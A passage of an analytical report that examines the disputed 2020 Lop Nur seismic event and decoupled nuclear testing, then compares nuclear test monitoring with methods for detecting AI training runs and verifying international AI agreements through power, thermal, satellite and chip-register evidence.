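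Norway's NORSAR published an analysis on 19 February. It found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the alleged time, with P waves that were strong compared with the S waves, as is often the case in explosions. But Liang quotes NORSAR's warning that earthquakes can look similar, especially in the records of a single good station. NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the accusation.

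Yeaw was a little more cautious when he addressed the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, calling the event a "probable explosion", according to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna. He said this judgement came from comparing the signal with those of past explosions and earthquakes, Newsday reported. China's ambassador to the conference rejected the accusation again.

### Locating an event from one station

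The station is at Makanchi, in eastern Kazakhstan. It is an array, so it can measure the direction a wave comes from. The distance comes from the gap between the P waves and the slower S waves. Just below the crust, P waves travel at roughly 8 kilometres a second and S waves at 4.5, so for an event *d* kilometres away

gap in seconds ≈ *d* / 4.5 − *d* / 8 ≈ 0.097 × *d*

Misjudging the gap by one second moves the estimated position about 10 kilometres nearer or further. For an event 870 kilometres away, an error of one degree in the direction moves the estimated position about 15 kilometres to the side. These errors partly cancel when several stations on different sides record the event, but they go uncorrected when only one station does.

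The CTBTO's published positions for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. Both are roughly 870 kilometres from Makanchi, in directions that differ by about 4 degrees. Direction estimates from a faint signal can easily be wrong by that much, so the two events may well have happened in the same place.

Yeaw placed the event at the test site, but the CTBTO's two positions are more than 100 kilometres from it (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). The test site is in almost the same direction from Makanchi as those positions but about 100 kilometres nearer, so the gap between the P and S waves should be some 10 seconds shorter for an event there. Misreading the gap by that much would be a large error, though an analyst could make it by mistaking one kind of S wave for another. The United States does not appear to have publicly explained the difference in location.

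*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (August 2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, says that national monitoring stations also recorded the event and that it took place beneath the test site. Records from even one or two more stations could narrow the location a great deal, but no government seems to have released any. According to Osugi, NORSAR found that only the Kazakh station had detected the events, which made it impossible to locate them exactly.

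The uncertainty would also have complicated an on-site inspection if the treaty had been in force. An inspection area can be at most 50 kilometres across in any direction, so one inspection could not have covered both published positions.

### P waves, S waves and a 12-second gap

Relying on one station weakens the identification too. An earthquake sends strong S waves in some directions and weak ones in others, so a station in a weak direction can record a P-to-S ratio like an explosion's. Averaging the ratio over stations around the event largely removes this problem, but nobody has published such an average for June 2020. NORSAR's Ben Dando told Brumfiel that the ratio was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and a natural event was still possible.

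Analysts had more data on a larger event, of magnitude mb 4.8, which stations recorded close to the test site on 27 February 2022. Its ground movement was about 110 times as large as that from an event of magnitude 2.75. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared the 2022 event's waves at stations across central Asia with those of earlier events and found that they resembled past earthquakes more than past nuclear tests. The event also shows that earthquakes happen near the test site, so location alone is weak evidence of a test.

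The second signal is harder to interpret. Two jolts close together can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it created, or from earthquakes, according to an article in *Science* quoted in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*. According to SWP, a collapse is "precisely" what happened at Lop Nur.

It is too confident to say that the second event was a cavity collapse. The cavities from North Korea's 2017 test and the American test Atrisco took at least eight minutes to collapse. A collapse within 12 seconds isn't impossible, but it fits poorly with successful decoupling, which works best when the cavity walls flex without breaking. A better sign of a collapse would be a second signal shaped like the first turned upside down, as in North Korea, but the Lop Nur record may be too faint for that comparison.

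### The satellite images

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change in the northern tunnel area, where China reportedly used to carry out explosions of less than 10 kilotons.

The analysis for CSIS, an American think tank, can't rule out a test. The site is large, and China could have used another part of it. A small explosion deep inside a tunnel might also leave no visible trace, especially if the chamber absorbed most of the shock.

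Rodgers and Bermudez also searched earthquake databases and found nothing at the test site that day. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away at 6:38 p.m. local time, or 10:38 GMT. It came 80 minutes after the disputed signals, so it was a separate event. These databases often omit events as small as magnitude 2.75 in such a remote region, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that no event occurred at the site.

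Other images show that China has been expanding the site. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Brumfiel about new equipment areas, more housing and at least one new tunnel. Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst quoted in the *Science* article, thinks two recently dug shafts are "most likely" for tests that produce a nuclear yield. The expansion makes future testing more plausible, but it is only indirect evidence about the events of 22 June 2020.

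### How a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, called "coupled", the device is packed in close contact with the rock, and the shock reaches the rock at a pressure of millions of atmospheres. In a decoupled test, the hot gas first expands into an empty chamber, which lowers its pressure before it pushes on the walls. If the pressure is low enough, the walls flex and spring back, sending out a much weaker wave.

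The chamber has to be big. Kitov (2026) says that a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres could hide about 1 kiloton. A kiloton of energy spread through that sphere's 33,500 cubic metres produces an average pressure of a few hundred atmospheres, comparable to the pressure under a kilometre or two of rock. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so 200 tonnes would need a sphere about 12 metres in radius. Digging it out would mean removing roughly 18,000 tonnes of rock, a substantial job but one that a country already tunnelling at the site could manage.

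The United States tried the method with a nuclear explosion called Sterling, in a salt dome in Mississippi, and the Soviet Union tried it at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield, also in a salt dome, was by a factor of 70, according to the 2012 National Academies report that Liang cites. That is less than a quarter of the maximum in Albert Latter's original theory.

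Hard rock contains cracks and is more difficult to shape into a large, stable cavity. The National Academies estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock. The cavity's shape also matters, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. Kitov reports a factor of only about 5 to 10 in trials with chemical explosives in long, tunnel-like cavities. A country preparing a secret test could not be sure in advance what factor it would achieve, and a mistake might make the explosion much easier to detect.

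The rock around the device determines which of these factors applies at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area well suited to decoupling because the test site is built into a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite or other rock. Nearby salt wouldn't help a tester whose chamber was in granite, so the hard-rock estimate is the better starting point.

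### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

Treating 2.75 as a body-wave magnitude, the Semipalatinsk relation gives

log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27

so Y is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tonnes. That is the yield of a fully coupled nuclear explosion in hard rock. If a cavity had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been roughly 110 to 220 tonnes.

Other starting estimates give quite different answers. The table shows each one multiplied by the decoupling factors above. The NORSAR estimate is the one Osugi reports, and the State Department estimate comes from SWP.

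| Starting estimate | Coupled (tonnes) | Tunnel-like cavity, 5–10 times | Hard rock, 20–40 times | Salt, 70 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk relation | 5 | 27–54 | 110–220 | 380 |
| State Department | 10 | 50–100 | 200–400 | 700 |
| NORSAR | 3–15 | 15–150 | 60–600 | 210–1,050 |
| Nevada relation | 36 | 180–360 | 720–1,440 | 2,500 |

Dando gave Brumfiel figures closer to the bottom row, perhaps tens of tons for a coupled explosion and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton for one in a cavity. All of these calculations are rough because the relations come mainly from much larger explosions, and seismologists have to extend them downward by a factor of a hundred or more. The decoupling factor also varies with chamber size, depth and wave frequency.

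The figures show that a decoupled test of a few hundred tonnes is possible, but not that one happened, because the calculation assumes a nuclear explosion in a cavity. A magnitude of 3.0 would have given 230 to 470 tonnes, which would have fitted the accusation just as well. The formula would give the same range for an earthquake of that magnitude.

SWP makes this mistake in one of its arguments. It multiplies 10 tonnes by the decoupling factor to get 200 to 400 tonnes, then says that so high a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since legal experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. But the high yield exists only if there was a cavity. Without one, a chemical charge of about 3 to 4 tonnes could have produced the same magnitude, using the Semipalatinsk relation and the ratios from the 1993 chemical explosion in Nevada. That much explosive could be part of a construction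 project or a military experiment. (Osugi suggests that advance notice of explosions over 300 tonnes might have prevented the suspicion, but a charge this small would not have needed notice.)

Earthquakes are also common enough to take seriously as an explanation. The number of earthquakes in a region usually rises about tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude, so there should be about 18 times as many above magnitude 2.75 as above 4.0. The CTBTO's bulletin for this region is incomplete below 4.0, and most events as small as the disputed ones never appear in it. Anyone who starts with a suspicious date and searches hard enough has a fair chance of finding some small event within a few hundred kilometres.

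The lack of radioactive evidence doesn't settle whether there was a nuclear explosion either. A 200-tonne nuclear explosion would produce about 2 × 10¹⁵ becquerels of Xe-133. If 1% escaped, the leak would be about half the 4 × 10¹³ becquerels that might have gone unnoticed after North Korea's 2009 test. Stations and winds were different in western China in 2020, but a small leak could easily have gone undetected there too.

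China had possible reasons to test. It had carried out only 45 tests before it stopped in 1996, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and it was expanding its arsenal. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that it might have wanted to check the safety of its warheads, develop smaller ones, or learn what a decoupled test looks like to a monitor. They also raise the possibility of an accident. In 1957 an American safety test, Coulomb-C, unexpectedly released the energy of 500 tons of TNT. An accident would explain a high yield in a safety experiment, but a team expecting almost no yield would have had less reason to dig a large chamber.

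The P-to-S ratio is some evidence of an explosion, and the American government may have better evidence that it has not released. Based on the public evidence, an earthquake and a chemical explosion are both still reasonable explanations.

### Looking for weaker signals with cross-correlation

Waveform cross-correlation, which seismologists also used to search for the supposed North Korean test of 2010, can find signals that ordinary detection software misses. Analysts slide the record of a known event, called a template or master event, along a new record from the same station. At each position they calculate

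*C* = Σ *xm* / √(Σ *x*² × Σ *m*²)

where *m* is the template, *x* is the stretch of new record beside it, and the sums run over all the samples. *C* is 1 when the two have exactly the same shape and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

The method can find a signal weaker than the noise because the signal's peaks line up with the template's, so its products *xm* are mostly positive and add up. The products for noise are positive and negative about equally often and mostly cancel. A 100-second signal between 2 and 4 hertz contains about 400 independent values, so random noise typically gives a *C* of around 1/√400, or 0.05. A signal with a fifth of the noise's amplitude would give about 0.2, four times as much.

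Kitov says that, in computer-generated noise, a template can be used to detect its own signal even when the signal has a tenth of the noise's amplitude. Detection is harder in real noise, which contains waves from other earthquakes that may resemble the template. The new event must also be close to the one that produced the template, because waves from more distant events take different paths and their shapes no longer match. The limit is several kilometres when the station is fairly near and tens of kilometres when it is very far away.

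Kitov applied the method to IMS records from 21 to 23 June 2020, for a block of western China that includes the test site. He had the date of the alleged test but not its time, so he also searched the days on either side. His 76 master events came from the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin. The software looked for matches at each station, then checked whether detections at several stations fitted a common source near the master event, allowing errors of up to two seconds in the arrival times. It gave more weight to stations that had often recorded earlier events in the same area.

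It found 30 candidate events: 12 on 21 June, 12 on 22 June and 6 on 23 June. The reviewed bulletin contained only one event for the same area and period, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 GMT on 22 June. This is almost certainly the magnitude 4.1 event that Rodgers and Bermudez found in the USGS data. Twenty of the candidates fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which Kitov takes as a hint that many came from open-pit mines and other industry. The disputed signals at 09:18 also fall within those hours, although Yeaw said they did not look like mine blasts.

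The result shows how much small activity can be missing from the bulletin, but it doesn't identify a test. No analyst reviewed the 30 candidates, and Kitov didn't link any of them to the events at 09:18. In earlier trials, analysts who reviewed lists made this way confirmed enough additional events to expand the bulletin by 50 to 70%. Many of the candidates are therefore probably real, but some may be chance matches.

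The choice of templates also limits the search. Kitov took them from bulletins that begin years after China's last declared test in 1996, so none was a known Chinese nuclear explosion. A small blast at the test site might have looked too different from all 76 templates to be detected. Kitov says cross-correlation can lower the detection threshold by about a factor of ten, or one magnitude unit. That would lower the bulletin's limit in this region from about 4.0 to around 3.0, still slightly above the magnitude of the disputed event. A record of an old test from the same tunnels could lower the threshold further, but only for new explosions close to the old one.

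### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel, in the northern part of its former nuclear test site in Nevada. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment was meant to improve detection of decoupled explosions, such as China's alleged test.

Researchers measured ground shaking, infrasound and electromagnetic signals. They also added radiotracers, radioactive substances that samplers can follow as gas moves through the rock, and recorded the weather, which affects sound and gas. Combining these measurements could show whether a muffled explosion leaves a recognisable pattern even when its seismic waves are weak. Rodgers and Bermudez mention similar American experiments earlier, between 2021 and 2023. They speculate that the results helped officials reinterpret data from 2020, which might explain why the accusation became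 firmer.

NNSA did not announce the size of the charge or how much the tunnel muffled the blast. The results may not transfer directly to Lop Nur, because P Tunnel runs through volcanic tuff, which is softer than granite, and chemical explosives heat the air in a chamber much less than a nuclear device does. The results could still help test the models for estimating decoupling in rock. If those models improve, analysts could apply them to the Makanchi record again, but they would need records from other stations to locate the 2020 events.

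## What a distant sensor receives from an explosion and from an AI training run

Whatever happened in western China on 22 June 2020, a station in another country recorded it from more than 700 kilometres away. Monitoring at that distance depends on five physical conditions, which underground nuclear explosions meet fairly well:

- The energy comes out suddenly, so the signal stands out from what the sensor recorded just before.
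- Rock, water and air carry the signal across borders, and no government can switch them off.
- Few other activities have the same signature of strong P waves, weak S waves and fresh xenon.
- Analysts know the background, because seismologists have catalogued earthquakes for decades and xenon stations keep measuring what reactors and isotope plants release.
- More than 2,000 past tests provide examples for comparison, some with known yields.

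A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, meets few of these conditions. Thousands of chips work steadily for weeks or months, so there is no sudden release of energy. Most of the signals fade within a few kilometres or stop at the edge of an electricity grid. The background also makes detection harder, because it comes largely from similar chips doing legal work, such as answering users' questions.

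There is also little to calibrate against. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews 160 documents on how data centres behave as loads on the grid and finds no model of a particular facility that anyone has successfully tested against a new, measured disturbance.

### The same energy, released slowly

The CTBTO puts its network's identification level at about 500 tonnes of TNT. A tonne of TNT releases 4.184 billion joules, so

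500 × 4.184 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹² joules

A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses a billion joules every second, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. It therefore gives off as much energy as the explosion in

2.1 × 10¹² / 10⁹ ≈ 2,100 seconds, or about 35 minutes

Sites of this size now exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives November estimates of about 1,037 megawatts for the computing equipment at New Carlisle (an Amazon site that Anthropic uses), 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures are capacities, which a site may divide among many jobs. But a run that used a full gigawatt for 90 days would release as much energy as 1,900 kilotons of TNT, more than seven times the estimated yield of North Korea's largest test.

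The data centre is hard to detect from far away because it releases this energy so slowly. A nuclear device releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. For a 500-tonne explosion, the average power is 2 × 10¹⁸ watts, two billion times the data centre's. The surrounding rock has no time to move out of the way, so a shock wave forms. Air and water carry away the data centre's heat without forming a shock wave.

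The International Data Centre's detection software would also miss a constant vibration, however strong, because its trigger responds to sudden rises in ground motion.

### What leaves a data centre

The table summarises six kinds of emission. Experiments support the entry for magnetic fields, and simulations support the one for power demand. The others are mostly inferences from how the equipment works.

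| Emission | Who could measure it | AI or other industry? | Training or serving users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand | The grid operator, or an inspector with a meter at the site | Not from the total alone | Probably, from a cycle of about one second |
| Heat | Anyone with thermal satellite images, for large sites | No | No |
| Cooling water | The water supplier, or someone downstream | No | No |
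| Noise | Someone near the site | No | Nobody seems to have shown it |
| Magnetic fields | Someone with a probe on a chip's power cable | Yes | Yes |
| Network traffic | The cable's operator, or someone tapping it | Perhaps | Perhaps |

A sensor cannot reliably use any of these emissions to distinguish a permitted run from a banned one. The banned run might be larger, use forbidden data or lack a licence, but the chips would behave in much the same way. A sensor could determine whether a run was banned only under a simple rule, such as a ban on all training at a particular site.

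### Power demand

Power demand is the most useful signal. In each step of a typical training run, all the chips calculate at once and then use less power while they exchange results, so the site's demand rises and falls about once a second. Chip measurements in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) show repeated dips in power during training and irregular bursts while a model answers requests.

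Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what a meter on a site's power supply would record. The rhythm drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and a test for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. Their method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and finds the path through them with the highest score:

score = (Σ *L* − Σ *J*) / 36

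*L* measures how strongly the demand fluctuates at the chosen frequency in one frame. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the fluctuation's power to the median power across all the frequencies searched. *J* is a penalty of one point for each 1/16 hertz that the chosen frequency changes between frames. A training rhythm has a high *L* in most frames and drifts slowly, so it incurs few penalties. In one example, a simulated site serving users scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

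With at least two readings a second, the method detected 96% or more of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator could hide up to 73% of the five-minute periods by varying the amount of work in each step, but the method caught 87% of such runs within a day. The disguise also made training less efficient, and a small test model needed 93% more computation to reach the same level of error.

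These results are promising, but the data were synthetic and the meter has to be on site. A large battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the demand, although a second meter on the battery would show it charging and discharging. Other repetitive work, such as running a finished model over a large batch of documents, can also cause an alarm.

Total energy use might put an upper limit on how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives such a limit for hidden computation from a power record, but Kimpson and colleagues consider these limits weak against an operator who is trying to cheat. The conversion from energy to computation also goes out of date as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in chips' computing per watt at about 1.6 times a year,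 so a conversion would be wrong by a factor of ten after five years. Seismologists can misjudge an explosion's yield by a factor of five if they compare it with the wrong test site, but their conversion for a given site stays valid because the rock doesn't change.

### How far the signal travels through the grid

Some of the training rhythm reaches instruments outside the site. Cheerla describes a year of precisely timed grid measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia. They contained a cycle of about 0.40 hertz that engineers first mistook for grid instability and later traced to data-centre workloads. Kimpson and colleagues found on real hardware that a control loop in a single chip can produce a similar frequency. But the loops in many chips are out of step, so their signals largely cancel. The combined signal from 100,000 chips would be only about 300 times as strong as one chip's,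 while a synchronised training rhythm would be 100,000 times as strong.

Oscillations at such frequencies can spread across a whole interconnection, a grid whose generators all run in step, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). Some interconnections cover many countries, as in continental Europe, so one country might detect a large training run in another. But China and the United States share no grid, so neither could detect the other's runs this way. A site with its own power station and no grid connection would send no such signal through the grid.

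Grid operators are also trying to suppress these swings, which can damage equipment. Southern Company, an American utility, limits them to 10 megawatts, or 1% of a gigawatt site's demand, at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 hertz. A malfunctioning generator can cause oscillations too, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas reliability official who compared the demand of AI data centres with that of steel mills. A distant observer would have to rule out such sources before attributing the swings to a training run.

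Data centres occasionally cause a sudden event on the grid. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand in northern Virginia switched to backup power after a single fault on a transmission line. Distant instruments can detect a loss of that size from its effect on the grid. Analysts can learn from it how the sites protect their equipment, but not what they were computing.

### Heat and cooling water

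Heat fades quickly with distance. If the warm air from a gigawatt site has spread over an area 1 kilometre wide and 500 metres high, a wind of 5 metres a second carries about 3 million kilograms of air through that area every second. A kilogram of air needs roughly 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, so the air is only about a third of a degree warmer. Ordinary weather changes the temperature by much more. Xenon also thins out as it drifts, but a station can still detect it by counting the decays of a rare isotope, while warm air has no comparable marker of its source.

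Satellites avoid this problem by observing the source directly. A square kilometre of ground in full midday sun receives about a gigawatt, so the data centre's heat stands out best at night and where the cooling equipment concentrates it. Friedland (2025) examined an Atlanta data centre using free thermal images from the Landsat 8 satellite. SatVu has published a much sharper image, at 3.5-metre resolution, showing the cooling systems and substations of a working bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. A thermal image can therefore show that a data centre is running, but it might not distinguish an AI site from a bitcoin mine.

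Ordinary satellite photographs can also sometimes show whether a site is operating. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged that a building at Huawei's 170-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia was running, partly because its cooling fans had coloured smears in the images. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan appears smeared.

The number and size of the fans also indicate how much heat a site can remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A statistical model used these details to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

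Water use is less informative. Removing a gigawatt of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 35,000 tonnes of water a day, which a water supplier would certainly notice. But power stations and factories evaporate water too, and some data centres, including the one in Abilene, use air-cooled chillers. Water use also changes too slowly to show the one-second rhythm of training.

### Noise, magnetic fields and network traffic

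Fans, transformers and generators make noise that neighbours can hear. There seems to be no published measurement of how far away a verifier could use this noise, but the limit is probably a few kilometres, because air absorbs audible sound much more than infrasound. Training's one-second rhythm is in the frequency range of the IMS infrasound stations, but the chips don't push on the air in time with it, and large fans change speed too slowly to follow it. Other industrial sites have similar machinery, so fan noise would not identify AI.

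Magnetic fields reveal much more, but only at very close range. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly because the chip draws less power while updating the model, since that step depends on memory speed.

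The researchers also tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The best disguise mixed small updates with a lot of serving, and the software caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

None of this would work from outside the fence. Most of the useful signal is below about 20 kilohertz, where radio wavelengths are at least 15 kilometres. A cable inside a building is a very poor antenna for such long waves, and its magnetic field falls steeply with distance.

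Network traffic can cross borders, but only through cables that somebody controls. A training run inside one site may send almost nothing out, while serving users requires constant traffic in and out. A carrier could see this difference in volume, but encryption would hide the content, and an operator could mask the volume with dummy traffic.

Spreading a run over several sites creates more traffic between them. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have over a gigawatt of capacity, about half of it for AI. If two sites exchange updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange is 2 terabytes. An exchange every second would take 16 terabits a second, which would be hard to overlook, but an exchange every 100 seconds would take 160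 gigabits a second, which might pass for ordinary traffic between data centres. Splitting the run would also reduce the heat and power demand at each site.

### Why very large sites are hard to hide

A gigawatt data centre is conspicuous during construction because it needs large halls, rows of cooling units and backup generators, and usually a substation. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which gives satellites many chances to photograph the work. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI found them by comparing buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana.

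Images have also shown sites that did not match what companies had announced or had permission to build. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35.

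This is a strong argument that a state could not secretly build one of the world's largest data centres above ground. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, go further and consider satellites reliable for detecting facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. That seems optimistic for sites nobody has reported. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to find from scratch. Epoch AI's list relies heavily on news, permits and company statements, and a government hiding a site would not publish a permit. On 3 December 2026 the list covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%), and its searchers often missed sites below 100 megawatts.

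Operators can also make a site less visible. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that they could put a data centre inside a power station, build it underground or pump its heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers underwater sites feasible for a run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 130 megawatts. Satellites would probably reveal the construction, but finding a completed site would be much harder. Disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting it under water.

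Even a perfect list of sites would show only where large runs could take place. Satellites had detected tunnelling near North Korea's test site since the late 1990s, but it took seismic waves and xenon to show that a nuclear test had happened. A completed data centre produces no comparable signal when a banned run begins.

Size will also become a less reliable guide to a site's computing power. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so record-breaking runs will probably stay easy to spot for some time. But if the energy efficiency of chips keeps improving by 1.6 times a year, a run that needs 100 megawatts today will need about 10 in five years. Governments enforcing a fixed limit on computation would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller buildings.

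## Proposals for a standing network to observe AI activity

No distant sensor can tell when a banned training run begins, so proposals for monitoring AI combine several kinds of evidence. Wasil and colleagues set out an early version in 2024. They wanted to detect two violations, an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run, and listed ten methods in three groups:

| What the methods need | Methods |
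|---|---|
| Little or no access to the suspected country | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| The country's permission | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Rules about hardware | Chips that report their location, chips that report unauthorised use |

A state can try to evade every method in the first group. It could buy chips through shell companies, make its own, or tell very few people about the project. Except for insider reports, these methods also reveal much more about where chips are than about what they are computing.

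Nobody has built such a network. Later proposals describe one with four main layers: satellite surveys, electricity and construction records, a register of chips, and instruments inside data centres that states have declared. How well these layers would work depends on how small a violation they have to find.

### The banned activity and its threshold

The test ban covers every nuclear explosion, but most AI training is legal and useful, so an agreement would have to define which training it bans. Proposals usually set a limit on total computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four would prohibit training above a specific limit, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. Training the largest models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP.

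An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training. Assuming a run achieves 40% of that, the time it takes to reach a limit is

time in seconds = limit / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

| Limit (FLOP) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

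A network enforcing the highest limit could concentrate on very large sites, but enforcing the lowest would require finding clusters of a thousand chips or fewer. That limit comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would also monitor clusters with as little computing power as 16 H100s.

The limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to drop to about 10²⁴ within ten years to cover the same abilities. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that no agreement could hold back a given ability indefinitely. They see monitoring the most advanced systems as a way to give governments time to prepare defences before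 the same abilities spread. This aim is more modest and more realistic than the test ban's.

Total computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. Someone could add a dangerous ability to an existing model with much less computation than the original training required. The draft treaty therefore has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. A state would still have to agree that these limits are right, and Baker and colleagues leave that question to other research.

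### Satellite surveys

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power supplies, and a state can collect them without permission. The Federation of American Scientists tested their value at two known sites. The first was the Ajman data centre, planned for 100 megawatts. Images from October 2024 supported the developer's announcement that work had begun. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but they were only nearing completion in August, though it may have meant something different by "steel structures". The developer had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025. It later gave December 2026 for the first phase, which was more consistent with the images.

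The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Estimates from its cooling equipment put its power at 200 to 500 megawatts, so the true value could have been a third lower or two-thirds higher than the company's published figure of 300. Aerial photographs had earlier shown unpermitted gas turbines there, but a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, within the 15 that the company was by then allowed. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports satellite measurements of nitrogen oxides from the power plant that supplies Colossus 2, at levels far above what the plant's permit implied.

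In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, had argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The wide range for Colossus supports their point about power. The Ajman images show that analysts can still use satellites to catch a misleading statement about construction. But the study started with the known locations of both sites, so it is weak evidence that satellites can find a secret one.

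Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts is based on a single open study. Its classifier recognised every facility above that size and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Cooling explains much of the difference. A building with 10,000 H100s might cover only 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, enough to reach the lowest limit in a month, could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket and so look like a normal commercial building. A hundred would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

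These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers underground and disguised buildings more likely hiding places than the seabed, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs and technicians can't replace a faulty part inside a sealed underwater capsule. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods because a determined state could evade satellite detection.

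### Electricity and construction records

Most commercial buildings use less electricity at night, while a data centre's demand stays high. Inspectors could therefore use an electricity company's records to find unexplained large loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, although the estimate probably misses many in China. Inspectors would also have to rule out bitcoin mines and factories that run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each draw about as much power as a 100-kilowatt data centre, which could run about 100 H100s.

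A government could forbid its electricity companies from sharing their records, and a site with its own power station might not appear in them. These records are therefore most useful in a country that has agreed to cooperate.

Building permits and orders for specialised equipment can reveal a site before it starts operating. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, does at nuclear facilities. Baker and colleagues suggest this to check that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms full of chips. Such inspections wouldn't help with an undeclared building. There seems to be no published test of these methods against a government that was falsifying its records.

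### A register of chips

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An agreement could require these companies and the chip designers to record each new chip. It could also require the chip's owners to report where they install it and when they destroy it.

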